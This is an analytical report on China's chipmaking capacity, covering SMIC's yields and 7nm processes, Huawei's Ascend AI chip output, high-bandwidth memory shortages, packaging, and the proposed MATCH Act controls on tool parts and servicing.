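Cutting defects from 0.3 to 0.1 per square centimetre gives a fab about a third more working phone chips from the same wafers, but 3.7 times as many of the largest AI chips. For those AI chips, learning to reduce defects can add more output than building another two production lines.

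Real defects tend to cluster, for example where a scratch or a burst of particles hits one part of the wafer. Several then land on the same chip, which would have failed anyway, and more of the other chips survive. A common refinement is

yield = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α)

where a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 2, a 6.5 cm² chip at 0.3 defects per square centimetre yields 26% instead of 14%. Neither formula covers chips that fail because a pattern is consistently wrong, or chips that work but run too slowly. Designers can also rescue some faulty AI chips by switching off the damaged cores and selling the rest as a weaker product.

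### How a fab learns

Engineers raise yield in repeated rounds. In each round, they run wafers, find out which chips failed and where, work out the likely cause and change the process. If each round removes 15% of the remaining defects, getting from 0.3 to 0.1 defects per square centimetre takes seven rounds, or 21 months if a round lasts three months. Engineers can save time by running only the part of the process they suspect, but they still need complete wafers to confirm that the change worked.

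Large volumes help a fab raise yield because many improvements are small. To be reasonably sure that a change has raised yield from 50% to 52%, a fab has to compare roughly 10,000 chips made with the change to 10,000 made without it. For phone chips, that takes about 22 wafers for each group. A busy fab can run dozens of such tests at once, while a fab that makes a few hundred wafers a month has to choose among them.

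Stable tools also help engineers learn from experiments. If an etcher drifts during a test, they can't tell whether the drift or their change moved the yield. Poor subcomponents could hold back a fab in this way even when its toolmakers can ship every machine it orders. For example, a power supply whose performance varies slightly from week to week may make many experiments useless, even if it ruins few wafers directly.

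Phone chips have given SMIC a lot of practice. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with its Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. If they all used chips of about 1.4 cm² made at a 70% yield, SMIC needed around 300,000 wafers, or 8,000 a month. That is far less than TSMC's volume but plenty for the kind of test described above.

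### What SMIC has made without EUV

By 2022, SMIC was shipping chips made on N+1, its first 7nm process. N+2 followed in 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, and N+3 in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030. Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3 and compared it with a phone chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm process.

They found that N+3 is slightly denser than N6, with 113 million transistors per square millimetre against 108 million. Its closest wires are 32.5 nm apart, compared with 36 nm in Intel's newest processors. SMIC achieved this by using quadruple patterning on its finest wiring layer, where N6 needs only double patterning. It also saved space by placing electrical contacts directly on top of the transistors' gates, which TSMC did not do on N6.

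Ahmad and Wagner conclude that SMIC achieves this density with a more complicated and expensive process that is harder to control. They also found only one library of standard circuit blocks on the chip, whereas TSMC offers a compact one and a faster one for N6. They attribute this to SMIC's smaller customer base and China's limited design software. A process becomes more useful as designers and fab engineers learn to adjust to each other, and SMIC has had fewer partners to do this with.

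In November 2025, McGuire told Congress that China "still cannot make 5nm or more advanced chips without EUV machines". The Kirin 9030, released at almost the same time, seemed to put this in doubt. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that N+3 remained significantly less scaled than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. But a week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as "approaching 5nm-class".

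The measurements support the first description. TSMC's 5nm process has about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, so N+3 is still about 18% less dense. The main core of Apple's M1, a 5nm chip from 2020, is 57% faster than the Kirin 9030's at similar power. Much of that comes from Apple's design, since its core does 35% more work per clock cycle. The remaining difference, about 16%, comes from a higher clock speed, and a better manufacturing process probably accounts for a lot of that.

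Huawei's 2026 phone chip does not change this. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reports Huawei's claim of a 55% gain in transistor density at the same process node. The gain comes from stacking two dies and dividing their combined transistor count by the area of one. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese report on the first photographs of the dies, quotes a pseudonymous analyst who says the logic die was made on N+3 and the memory die on the older N+2.

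McGuire's statement therefore still holds for the chips Huawei was selling in late 2026, if "5nm" means the density of TSMC's process, but it is wrong as a claim about what is possible. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 process could match TSMC's 5nm density without EUV, though two more wiring layers might then need quadruple patterning. TrendForce relays a report that SMIC is already developing what some call "5-nanometer-like" technology. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, expects Huawei to use N+4 in an AI chip due in late 2028. Elsewhere in the same testimony, McGuire said more cautiously that any Chinese 5nm chips would probably have very low yields. That claim may well stay true for longer than the first.

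### What yields does SMIC get?

SMIC does not publish its yields, and the figures in circulation range from 20% to 70%.

In *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, Tom's Hardware relayed a 20% yield for the Ascend 910B, made on N+2, but doubted the figure because production would make no financial sense at that level. It later reported a yield of about 20% for AI chips that SMIC makes for the Chinese designer Cambricon. Wccftech carried a tipster's claim that SMIC's "5nm" process yields 60–70%, but another tipster said the claim was made up. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a Huawei phone chip in a calculation.

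| Product | Yield | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 20% | Press report whose wording may have been misunderstood |
| Cambricon AI chips | About 20% | Press report; includes chips that miss speed or voltage targets as failures |
| SMIC "5nm" | 60–70% | Disputed rumour |
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 70% | Assumption |

The low and high yield figures refer to chips of very different sizes, which explains at least part of the gap between them. The Kirin 9020 measures 1.37 cm², so under the Poisson formula a 70% yield implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The same defect density gives an 18% yield for a 6.65 cm² die, the size used in the 910C. If defects are moderately clustered (α = 2), a 70% yield on the smaller chip implies about 26% on the larger one. A fab could therefore get 70% on phone chips and about 20% on large AI chips from the same process.

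This weakens Tom's Hardware's objection, though it doesn't prove that either figure is right, since the 70% is only an assumption. A 20% yield would be ruinous for a company that could order from TSMC instead, but Huawei can't legally do that, and it has Beijing's support. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that SMIC gave only a small part of its advanced capacity to Ascend dies because phone processors made better business sense.

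Huawei has since made its AI dies smaller, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 4 cm² each. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, a die that size yields 35%, compared with 18% for the larger die, so the same wafer gives about twice as much working silicon. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* likewise suggests that small dies joined by advanced packaging could give Chinese AI chips reasonable yields. Huawei gets less silicon in each chip and has to connect the dies, but it doesn't have to wait for SMIC to reduce its defects.

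How yields have changed by late 2026 is uncertain. Patel and colleagues expected them to improve as SMIC's 7nm processes matured. An analyst at TechInsights, quoted by Tom's Hardware, expected "significant yield challenges" on N+3 because of its tightly spaced wires. Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) reported that yields were getting worse as SMIC moved to quadruple patterning. Both views could be right, since yields on the 7nm N+2 process could be improving while N+3 starts again from a lower level. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950 uses N+3, so low yields on N+3 would affect AI chip production.

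TSMC also made its first 7nm process without EUV, so immersion lithography alone can't explain a poor yield on N+2. SMIC has had to work without American servicing and some of the newest tools, which must explain part of the difference in yield. But even if SMIC got ASML's best immersion scanner, its engineers would need months to adjust their recipes before yields rose much. The lack of EUV matters more on N+3, because SMIC is pushing immersion scanners further than TSMC had to.

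A fab can also make up for low yield, unlike a missing tool, by running more wafers. Two wafers at a 20% yield produce as many working chips as one wafer at 40%. Yield is therefore a strict limit only when wafers are scarce, and Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that memory would limit Huawei's AI chip production before SMIC's wafer supply did.

### What happened when the Americans left?

Toolmakers' engineers repair machines and also help fabs tune them, using experience from other customers. US rules issued in October 2022 barred US persons from doing this work at advanced Chinese fabs. According to McGuire, all US companies then stopped maintaining tools at those fabs, both on site and remotely.

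If SMIC had depended on these people, its yields would probably have fallen and its progress towards new nodes would probably have stopped, but neither seems to have happened. N+2 chips went on sale less than a year after the rules took effect, although SMIC must have begun developing the process before then. N+3 is better evidence because it arrived three years after the rules, and its most difficult features go beyond anything in N+2.

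The withdrawal may still have slowed SMIC. McGuire testified that China's lag in advanced logic grew from two generations in 2019 to three in 2025, though the lack of EUV could explain that by itself. Patel and colleagues describe SMIC as struggling to get Ascend production going. Nobody can say how good its yields would be if Lam's and Applied's engineers had stayed.

SMIC also kept much of its foreign help, since allied companies still service its tools. Many of those tools predate the controls, so its engineers had years of experience with them. The episode shows that SMIC could do without American engineers while it had familiar tools and allied support, but it gives little evidence of what would happen if the Dutch and Japanese left too.

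Another test has now begun at Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government told SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, and that SMIC is doing so. *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, a heise online article citing Reuters, gives a target of several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. If Hua Hong soon gets yields close to SMIC's, Chinese companies can pass the know-how for raising yield to each other fairly easily, and controls aimed at SMIC alone will matter less. If Hua Hong needs years, most of that know-how is in SMIC's engineers and its particular set of tools.

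### The cost of replacing a proven tool

If a fab replaces an American etcher with a Chinese one that meets the same specification, it still has to qualify the whole machine, much as it would a new part. Even a small difference in the shape of the etched trench may force engineers to adjust the cleaning and deposition steps that follow.

A lower purchase price rarely makes up for a loss of yield. Suppose a foreign etcher costs $5 million and a Chinese one is 30% cheaper, which saves $1.5 million. Each processes 2,000 wafers a month, and a finished wafer is worth $10,000. If the Chinese machine ruins an extra 2% of the chips, the fab loses $400,000 a month, which wipes out the saving in less than four months. The fab has also paid for the engineers' time and for an etcher that made nothing during the trials.

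Frequent tool swaps also slow learning. In the earlier example, each three-month round removed 15% of defects, and the fab went from 0.3 to 0.1 defects per square centimetre in 21 months. If the fab also introduces a new domestic tool in every round, and each one adds 10% more defects until engineers have tuned it, the net reduction per round is only 6.5%. The same improvement then takes 17 rounds, or more than four years. Swapping several tools at once would finish the changes sooner, but it would make it much harder for engineers to tell which tool was causing which defects.

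A fab manager whose pay or reputation depends on yield therefore has good reason to keep the foreign tool, even if the Chinese one is nearly as good. Chinese toolmakers, like new part makers, then struggle to get the production wafers they need in order to improve. TrendForce's analysts told Electronics360 that Chinese tools still need stability testing on working production lines and higher yields.

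Beijing's minimum share of domestic tools applies to new fabs, where it does the least harm because a new line has no established yield to lose. It still creates extra work if the line is meant to copy an existing process. SMIC developed its 7nm recipes largely on foreign machines, so a company that licenses those recipes and installs Chinese tools will have to redo some of the development.

### Why Huawei coordinates toolmakers and fabs

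The first fab to try a new tool pays for the ruined wafers and the lost time. Once the toolmaker has fixed the faults, every other fab can buy the better machine without sharing those costs. Each fab would therefore rather let another go first, even if they would all gain from a domestic supplier.

Huawei has more reason to bear the cost because it invests in toolmakers, needs the chips, and has access to fabs where it can try the machines. Stanciuc writes that China previously had no one with enough money and influence to make a fab commit to an unproven domestic tool, such as the Yuliangsheng scanner.

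Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, 27% more than in 2023, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They say some of the tools are for reverse engineering and others for fabs that Huawei staffs itself. They expect these fabs to help Huawei test changes faster and improve yields together with SMIC. They also describe SiCarrier as Huawei's own tool company, though Huawei denies any affiliation.

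Huawei's phones also help, because it can put a costly, low-yield chip in its most expensive models first and move it to cheaper ones as production improves. It seems to be doing this with the Kirin 9050 Pro, which it uses only in the Mate 90 Pro Max and above. The analyst quoted by IT之家 thinks each of the chip's dies should yield better than its larger predecessor, but that the finished package may still have a low yield. If 70% of each kind of die worked and Huawei bonded them without testing them first, only about half of the pairs would have two good dies. Phone sales can pay for Huawei to practise stacking dies before it tries this on AI chips, which Epoch AI expects it to do in 2030.

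This arrangement makes fabs less reluctant to try Chinese tools, but trying them still costs money, because SMIC can't sell the 7nm wafers it uses to debug a domestic etcher. Spreading production over SMIC, Hua Hong and Huawei's own fabs also leaves each with fewer wafers to learn from, unless they share their data. Huawei may be able to insist on sharing where it pays for the tools, but the fabs also compete for customers and engineers.

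## What limits the number of AI chips China makes now?

China does not need its own tools to make AI chips in 2026, because SMIC makes its processors on imported machines. A shortage of parts at Chinese toolmakers therefore need not limit chip output. Demand isn't the limit either. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that buyers had taken all the available 910Cs, and Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad. Some input is running short, probably high-bandwidth memory in late 2026.

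### How many AI chips does China make?

IAPS expects China's 2026 output of AI chips to be only 1–2% of what US companies produce. It doesn't explain the figure, which must refer to computing power, because the gap in the number of chips is much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei alone will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips and Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips.

Analysts compare different chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak computing power of an Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. An Ascend 950 is worth about half an H100, and the older 910C about three-quarters. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei makes just under 4% as much, or up to 6% at the extremes of the uncertainty range.

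Epoch AI based its estimate on how many chips each source of memory could support. The last column below is a rough conversion of its unit figures.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
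| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The chips with Chinese memory come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output. IAPS's figure of 1–2% compares domestic production with the output of all US companies, including Google and AMD, so it is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate if it excludes chips that rely on foreign memory.

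The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic. It argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output, which implies that Huawei is starting from less than 0.5% of that output. That is close to Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM alone, but far too low if it covers all the chips Huawei ships.

Estimates for 2025 agree better. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 800,000 Ascends, and SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. For 2026, IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies. At two dies per chip, that is up to 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Huawei's switch to the 950 may explain some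 of the difference, because the 950's dies are smaller and more of them fit on a wafer. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

Chinese designers other than Huawei add less computing power than their unit sales suggest. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the combined computing power of all domestic AI chips sold up to early 2026 at about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounted for 78% of that. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had sold an estimated 470,000 chips, equivalent to only 70,500 H100s.

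Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated how many chips were in use at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling units on satellite images and estimated how much heat the units could remove, which indicates how much power the servers can draw. They then assumed each building was filled with the chips Huawei had been selling four months before the building opened. This gave about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s in computing power, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

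Horinger is only a partial check on production, because the study took the mix of chips from Epoch AI's own sales estimates. Those estimates put 910C sales at 907,000 by the end of March 2026. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Even if all three sites used only 910Cs, they would hold roughly a third of the 907,000. The rest may be spread over many smaller data centres, or Huawei may have sold fewer than Epoch AI estimates.

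### How many scanners do these chips need?

Suppose an immersion scanner exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time. Each wafer needs 35 immersion exposures and holds 80 processor dies, of which 30% work. Then

exposures a year = 200 × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ 1.4 million

wafers a year = 1.4 million / 35 ≈ 40,000

good dies a year = 40,000 × 80 × 0.3 ≈ 960,000

One scanner could therefore print nearly a million good dies a year. The assumed speed is cautious, since ASML's current immersion scanners can expose 330 wafers an hour. Eighty dies per wafer is about right for the 910C, whose dies measure 6.65 cm². A wafer has the area for 106 of them, but its round edge spoils about a quarter. The 30% yield is slightly optimistic for dies of that size. The number of exposures is the least certain input, because it depends on how SMIC splits its finest layers and which layers it leaves to simpler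 scanners.

Each Ascend chip uses two dies. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of earlier Ascends survived packaging, and at that rate 1.5 million finished chips require 3.75 million good dies. The table also covers less favourable assumptions and the 950's smaller dies.

| Case | Good dies per scanner a year | Scanners needed for 1.5 million Ascends |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions above | 960,000 | 4 |
| 60 exposures per wafer and 20% yield | 370,000 | 10 |
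| Ascend 950 dies: 143 per wafer, 35% yield | 2.0 million | 2 |
| Chinese scanner: 150 wafers an hour, running 60% of the time | 540,000 | 7 |

China has an estimated 270 ASML scanners that can make 7nm chips, 27 times as many as the worst case requires. Even if the calculation is wrong by a factor of ten, the country has enough scanners for its current output of Ascend chips.

SMIC also uses its scanners to make Huawei's phone chips, which probably take around 8,000 wafers a month and would occupy two or three more machines. Other companies own many of the 270 scanners. Test wafers and repeated exposures also take up scanner time, and fabs often send a wafer back to the same scanner for its critical layers to keep overlay errors small. This lost time could multiply the number of scanners SMIC needs, but probably not by enough to make scanners the limit.

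The calculation also leaves out every other type of tool. If an etching chamber takes three minutes per wafer and runs as much of the time as the scanner, a fab needs ten chambers to keep up with one scanner, even with only one etch after each exposure. A fab could have idle scanners and still be short of etchers or inspection tools.

The last row of the table shows why the number of scanners is a poor measure of tool independence. Seven Chinese scanners could in theory print all of Huawei's AI chips, and Yuliangsheng reportedly planned to build 12 in 2026, but a scanner makes no good dies if it can't align 7nm patterns.

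### Does SMIC have enough 7nm wafers?

SMIC's capacity for chips at 7nm and below reflects the limits of all its tools, not just its scanners. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues conservatively forecast that this capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026. In their baseline scenario, Ascend chips need at most 20,000 wafers a month, so they expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025.

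The conclusion holds even at low yields. With 20,000 wafers a month, Huawei could get enough dies for all 1.5 million Ascends if about 13% of the dies worked. Even the more pessimistic reports put SMIC's yields on large chips above that.

Huawei's AI chips compete for the remaining capacity with its own phone chips and with other designers' chips. In *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, James sees Cambricon's target as a test of how much AI silicon SMIC's N+2 process can support. If each Cambricon chip used one die the size of a 910C die and 20% of the dies worked, 500,000 chips would take about 2,600 wafers a month. With 20,000 for Ascends and 8,000 for phones, the total would be roughly 31,000 wafers a month, still well within SMIC's forecast capacity.

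There are reasons to be less confident. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, JP Morgan's analysts were cautious about SMIC's output and expected Cambricon to get only 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from it in 2026. They also estimated that turning a wafer into finished chips takes about six months, and that packaging and assembly take two more. Most chips finished in 2026 must therefore have been started between spring 2025 and spring 2026, when SMIC had less capacity. The forecast of 60,000 wafers also doesn't separate N+2 from N+3, so SMIC could have spare N+2 wafers and still be short of the N+3 wafers that the Ascend 950 needs.

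Huawei's past sales don't show what limits China's production of AI chips, because Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC. The 910Bs and 910Cs it sold up to March 2026 contain about 2.4 million dies, and making them would have taken about 3 million, allowing for packaging losses. TSMC's dies could have supplied nearly all of them. SMIC made some Ascend dies in those years, but 2026 is the first year Huawei has had to rely on it for most of its AI processors.

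CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) argues that limited access to lithography keeps China from making either logic or memory chips at the quality and volume it needs. Memory could still be the bottleneck, because China could fall short in both and have too little memory for the processors it does make.

### Where does Huawei get its memory?

HBM is harder to make than ordinary DRAM, partly because each die added to the stack is another chance for the stack to fail. If each layer survives the process 97% of the time, 78% of eight-layer stacks work, but only 69% of twelve-layer ones.

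Chinese companies bought about 13 million memory stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes Huawei got 80% of them and will run out in 2026. Huawei would then depend on Chinese producers and smugglers, unless it used other kinds of memory.

CXMT had 10% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 but has little experience with HBM. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported in late October that the company expected to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type, within two months. Only 20–30% of its output met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. If CXMT reached 70%, it would get about three times as much usable memory from the same wafers. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3.

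CXMT is also putting more wafers into HBM. SemiAnalysis, as cited by Epoch AI, expects it to go from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. TrendForce relays a report that CXMT has begun making HBM3E on a small scale and plans a large expansion in 2027, and that Cambricon and T-Head are testing the product.

But Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote on November 25 that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that CXMT and XMC will supply enough for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. Each chip needs four stacks, so the two companies would have to deliver almost a million working stacks. Without that supply, Huawei's output would fall to about 1.26 million chips, equivalent to 760,000 H100s. Huawei uses its own brand names for the 950's memory and has not said who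 makes it. The Japanese technology site すまほん!! reports in *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026) that Huawei plans to present an HBM design at a conference in February 2027, but producing it would still require factory capacity.

Prices are the best evidence that memory is scarce. According to a Shenzhen broker cited by The Information, one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier (relayed in Stan 2026, *HBM smuggling*). Part of the rise reflects a worldwide shortage. But Chinese buyers typically pay several times as much as buyers elsewhere (Reuters 2026, *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*), and export controls are the obvious reason for the difference.

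The cost is raising the price of finished products. By September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a card with the Ascend 950DT, up 20–50% from two months earlier. Four stacks at $4,000 each would make up over 40% of that price.

Chinese companies are also working hard to get around the shortage, as one would expect if memory is the binding constraint. Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find their own HBM. Smugglers attach Korean memory to nearly useless processors, because whether US rules restrict such a package depends on its processor. They ship the packages to Hong Kong and carry them in luggage into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory, breaking many stacks. These details come largely from anonymous dealers, and nobody knows how much memory arrives this way.

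Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled memory in 2026 may be too high. Epoch AI treats unusually high revenue at two memory distributors as smuggling and converts it into memory at $15 per gigabyte. The broker's current price works out to $110–170 per gigabyte, depending on the size of the stack. If the distributors now charged that much, the same revenue would represent about a tenth as much memory. But they may charge far less than a broker in Shenzhen, so the correction could be smaller.

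Huawei has also designed one of its chips around the HBM shortage. The 950PR has the same processor dies as the 950DT, but seems to use memory similar to that in phones and laptops, with less than half the bandwidth of the 950DT's memory. Huawei aims the 950PR at the first stage of answering a query, when the chip processes the user's text and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads. Generating the answer requires much more memory traffic, so Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT. Huawei would have little reason to make half its AI chips this way if it had plenty of HBM.

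### Could packaging be the limit?

In an AI chip, the processor dies and HBM sit on an interposer, a slice of silicon with very dense wiring. If the assembly fails, the packaging plant usually loses the good processors and memory in it. Poor packaging therefore makes the memory shortage worse. Raising the packaging yield from 80% to 95% would give Huawei 19% more chips from the same supply of HBM.

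China is stronger in packaging than in most other parts of chipmaking. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and US controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding and cutting dies. The evidence against a packaging bottleneck is indirect, because figures for how many large AI packages these companies can assemble are hard to find. Buyers are smuggling memory and paying several times its normal price, but there are no comparable reports about packaging.

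Packaging will matter more as Huawei follows its roadmap, because the company plans to get most of its performance gains by putting more silicon in each chip.

| Ascend chip | Expected | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Early 2026 | 128 GB of slower memory, 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | Late 2026 | Up to 144 GB of HBM, 4 TB/s |
| 960 | 2027 | About twice the computing power, still on N+3 |
| 970 | Late 2028 | Twice as much again, probably on N+4, 14.4 TB/s |
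| 980 | 2029 | No stacked logic |
| 990 | 2030 | First Ascend with LogicFolding |

Huawei showed an accelerated version of the roadmap in September 2026 (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*), so some of these chips may arrive earlier. The 970 should have four times the computing power of the 950, but Epoch AI expects N+4 to increase transistor density by only 20%. Without other improvements, each 970 would need about 3.3 times as much processor silicon. SMIC would have to supply more wafers per chip, and the packaging plants would have to assemble larger and more fragile packages. The memory would have to improve too. Huawei has reportedly told customers that the 960DT will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which neither company can legally sell to China.

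### How strong is the case for memory?

If Huawei could buy as much HBM as it wanted, its output would probably rise a lot before it ran out of processors, though packaging might limit output first. At 20,000 SMIC wafers a month, it could make about 2 million chips the size of the Ascend 950 a year with a 15% yield, or nearly 5 million with a 35% yield.

The price of the 950PR fits this explanation less well. The chip needs no HBM, yet its price rose from roughly 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 by September. If SMIC had plenty of spare wafers, Huawei could have made more 950PRs to meet demand. The increase could therefore mean that N+3 wafers or packaging are in short supply. HBM would then limit production of the 950DT, while wafers or packaging limited the 950PR. But the chip's ordinary memory may instead have become scarce or expensive, or buyers may have turned to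 the 950PR because they couldn't get enough chips with HBM.

HBM is therefore very likely the binding constraint on the AI chips China most wants, those with enough bandwidth to train models and generate answers quickly. There is perhaps a 75% chance that it also limits China's total computing power from new AI chips. The most plausible alternative is a shortage of N+3 wafers. Scanners themselves are unlikely to be the constraint, and there is no evidence that a shortage of parts for Chinese-built tools is limiting AI chip output in 2026.

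Tools still affect the memory shortage indirectly. To make HBM, CXMT has to etch deep holes through each die and fill them with copper. US controls cover the Lam tools that etch these holes and the deposition tools that fill them, but not Tokyo Electron's etchers. Better access to tools might help CXMT raise its output and yields over the next year or two, whereas a shipment of finished Korean HBM would let Huawei assemble more chips within months.

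## Would cutting off parts and servicing slow China or speed its substitution?

A ban on parts and servicing would probably both slow China and speed its substitution. It would hold back Chinese toolmakers and cause China's foreign machines to deteriorate, but it would also give Chinese suppliers customers they could not otherwise win. The main proposal for such a ban is the MATCH Act, which in early December 2026 was close to passing as part of the annual US defence bill.

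### What the MATCH Act would do

The original U.S. House text of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would require officials to draw up two lists. One would cover tools and components that China and other countries of concern do not make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The other would cover factories to cut off, including any Chinese fab that makes advanced chips. Existing foreign-owned fabs would be exempt.

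Washington would then ask every allied country that makes listed equipment to match its controls. Components count as equipment, so this could include Switzerland, Germany and South Korea as well as the Netherlands and Japan. If a country missed the deadline, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's exports. It would claim authority over any foreign product that contains any controlled American content or a chip designed or made using US technology. It already claims similar authority under the December 2024 rules, but exempts 33 countries.

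In committee three weeks later, Baumgartner, the bill's sponsor, offered a milder version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| Provision | Original, April 2 | Amended, April 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Exports to listed factories | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
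| Servicing at listed factories | Policy of denial | Licence required |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | All their factories | Only those that make advanced chips |
| Tools covered from the start | Include all immersion DUV scanners, and tools that make the vertical connections through HBM dies | Mainly entries in existing control lists |

Both versions also ban parts for Chinese toolmakers by treating all their plants as listed factories. The ban would cover AMEC, which apparently was left off the Entity List in December 2024, and would stop NAURA from replacing an American valve with a Swiss one.

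The MATCH Act defines "servicing" broadly to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, remote help, training and process adjustments, so it would restrict know-how as well as maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the resulting controls "almost immutable" because no president could undo them alone, but both House versions expire after five years.

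*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), posted by the Office of Senator Banks, reported in July that the Senate's defence bill would include the act. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it to the final package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to agree, and that the compromise gives allies 150 days. Congress planned to vote before its year-end recess. If the act became law on December 31, the 150 days would end on May 30, 2027.

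Negotiators also softened the rule on servicing. According to Faisal, ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban. The rule's effect would depend on who decides the applications. When one toolmaker needed licences to supply SMIC, officials approved far more of its applications than they denied. The White House has told European officials that the act is Congress's initiative, and ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce it only as much as it must.

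### New Chinese tools without imported parts

Chinese toolmakers coped with the loss of American parts in 2024 partly by buying from allied countries. If the allies stopped selling too, a toolmaker could use its stock, switch to a Chinese supplier or turn to smugglers. How long it went without a part would depend on a simple sum:

gap = months to qualify a replacement − months of notice − months of stock

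Suppose a replacement chuck takes 36 months to qualify and the toolmaker has 12 months of stock. A ban without notice leaves a 24-month gap. If the toolmaker gets five months' notice and buys chucks at three times its usual rate, it adds ten months of stock, and the gap shrinks to nine months. With eight months' notice, roughly the 240 days in the amended version, the gap disappears.

The House texts require officials who want to extend the deadline to certify that doing so serves national security despite the risk of further stockpiling. Toolmakers may struggle to stockpile in 2027, however, because components are scarce worldwide, and a company that has to wait 24 months for an imported RF power supply can't triple its purchases within five months.

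A ban is also easier to enforce when few companies make the part. Suppose each foreign supplier has a 90% chance of stopping all sales to China, including sales through middlemen, and the chances are independent. The chance that every supplier stops is 81% if there are two and 35% if there are ten. One remaining seller might not be able to supply every Chinese toolmaker, but it could keep the most important production going.

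| Part | Foreign suppliers | Chinese alternative | Likely effect of a ban by all allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF power supplies | Two dominant American companies and a few others | Products for 28nm | Large for 7nm tools, smaller for 28nm |
| Electrostatic chucks | Mainly Japanese, also American and Korean | Several companies still developing them | Large if Japan enforces it |
| DUV light sources | Cymer and Gigaphoton | RSLaser, with a short record | Large for new scanners |
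| Machined chamber parts | Many | In volume for 7nm | Small |

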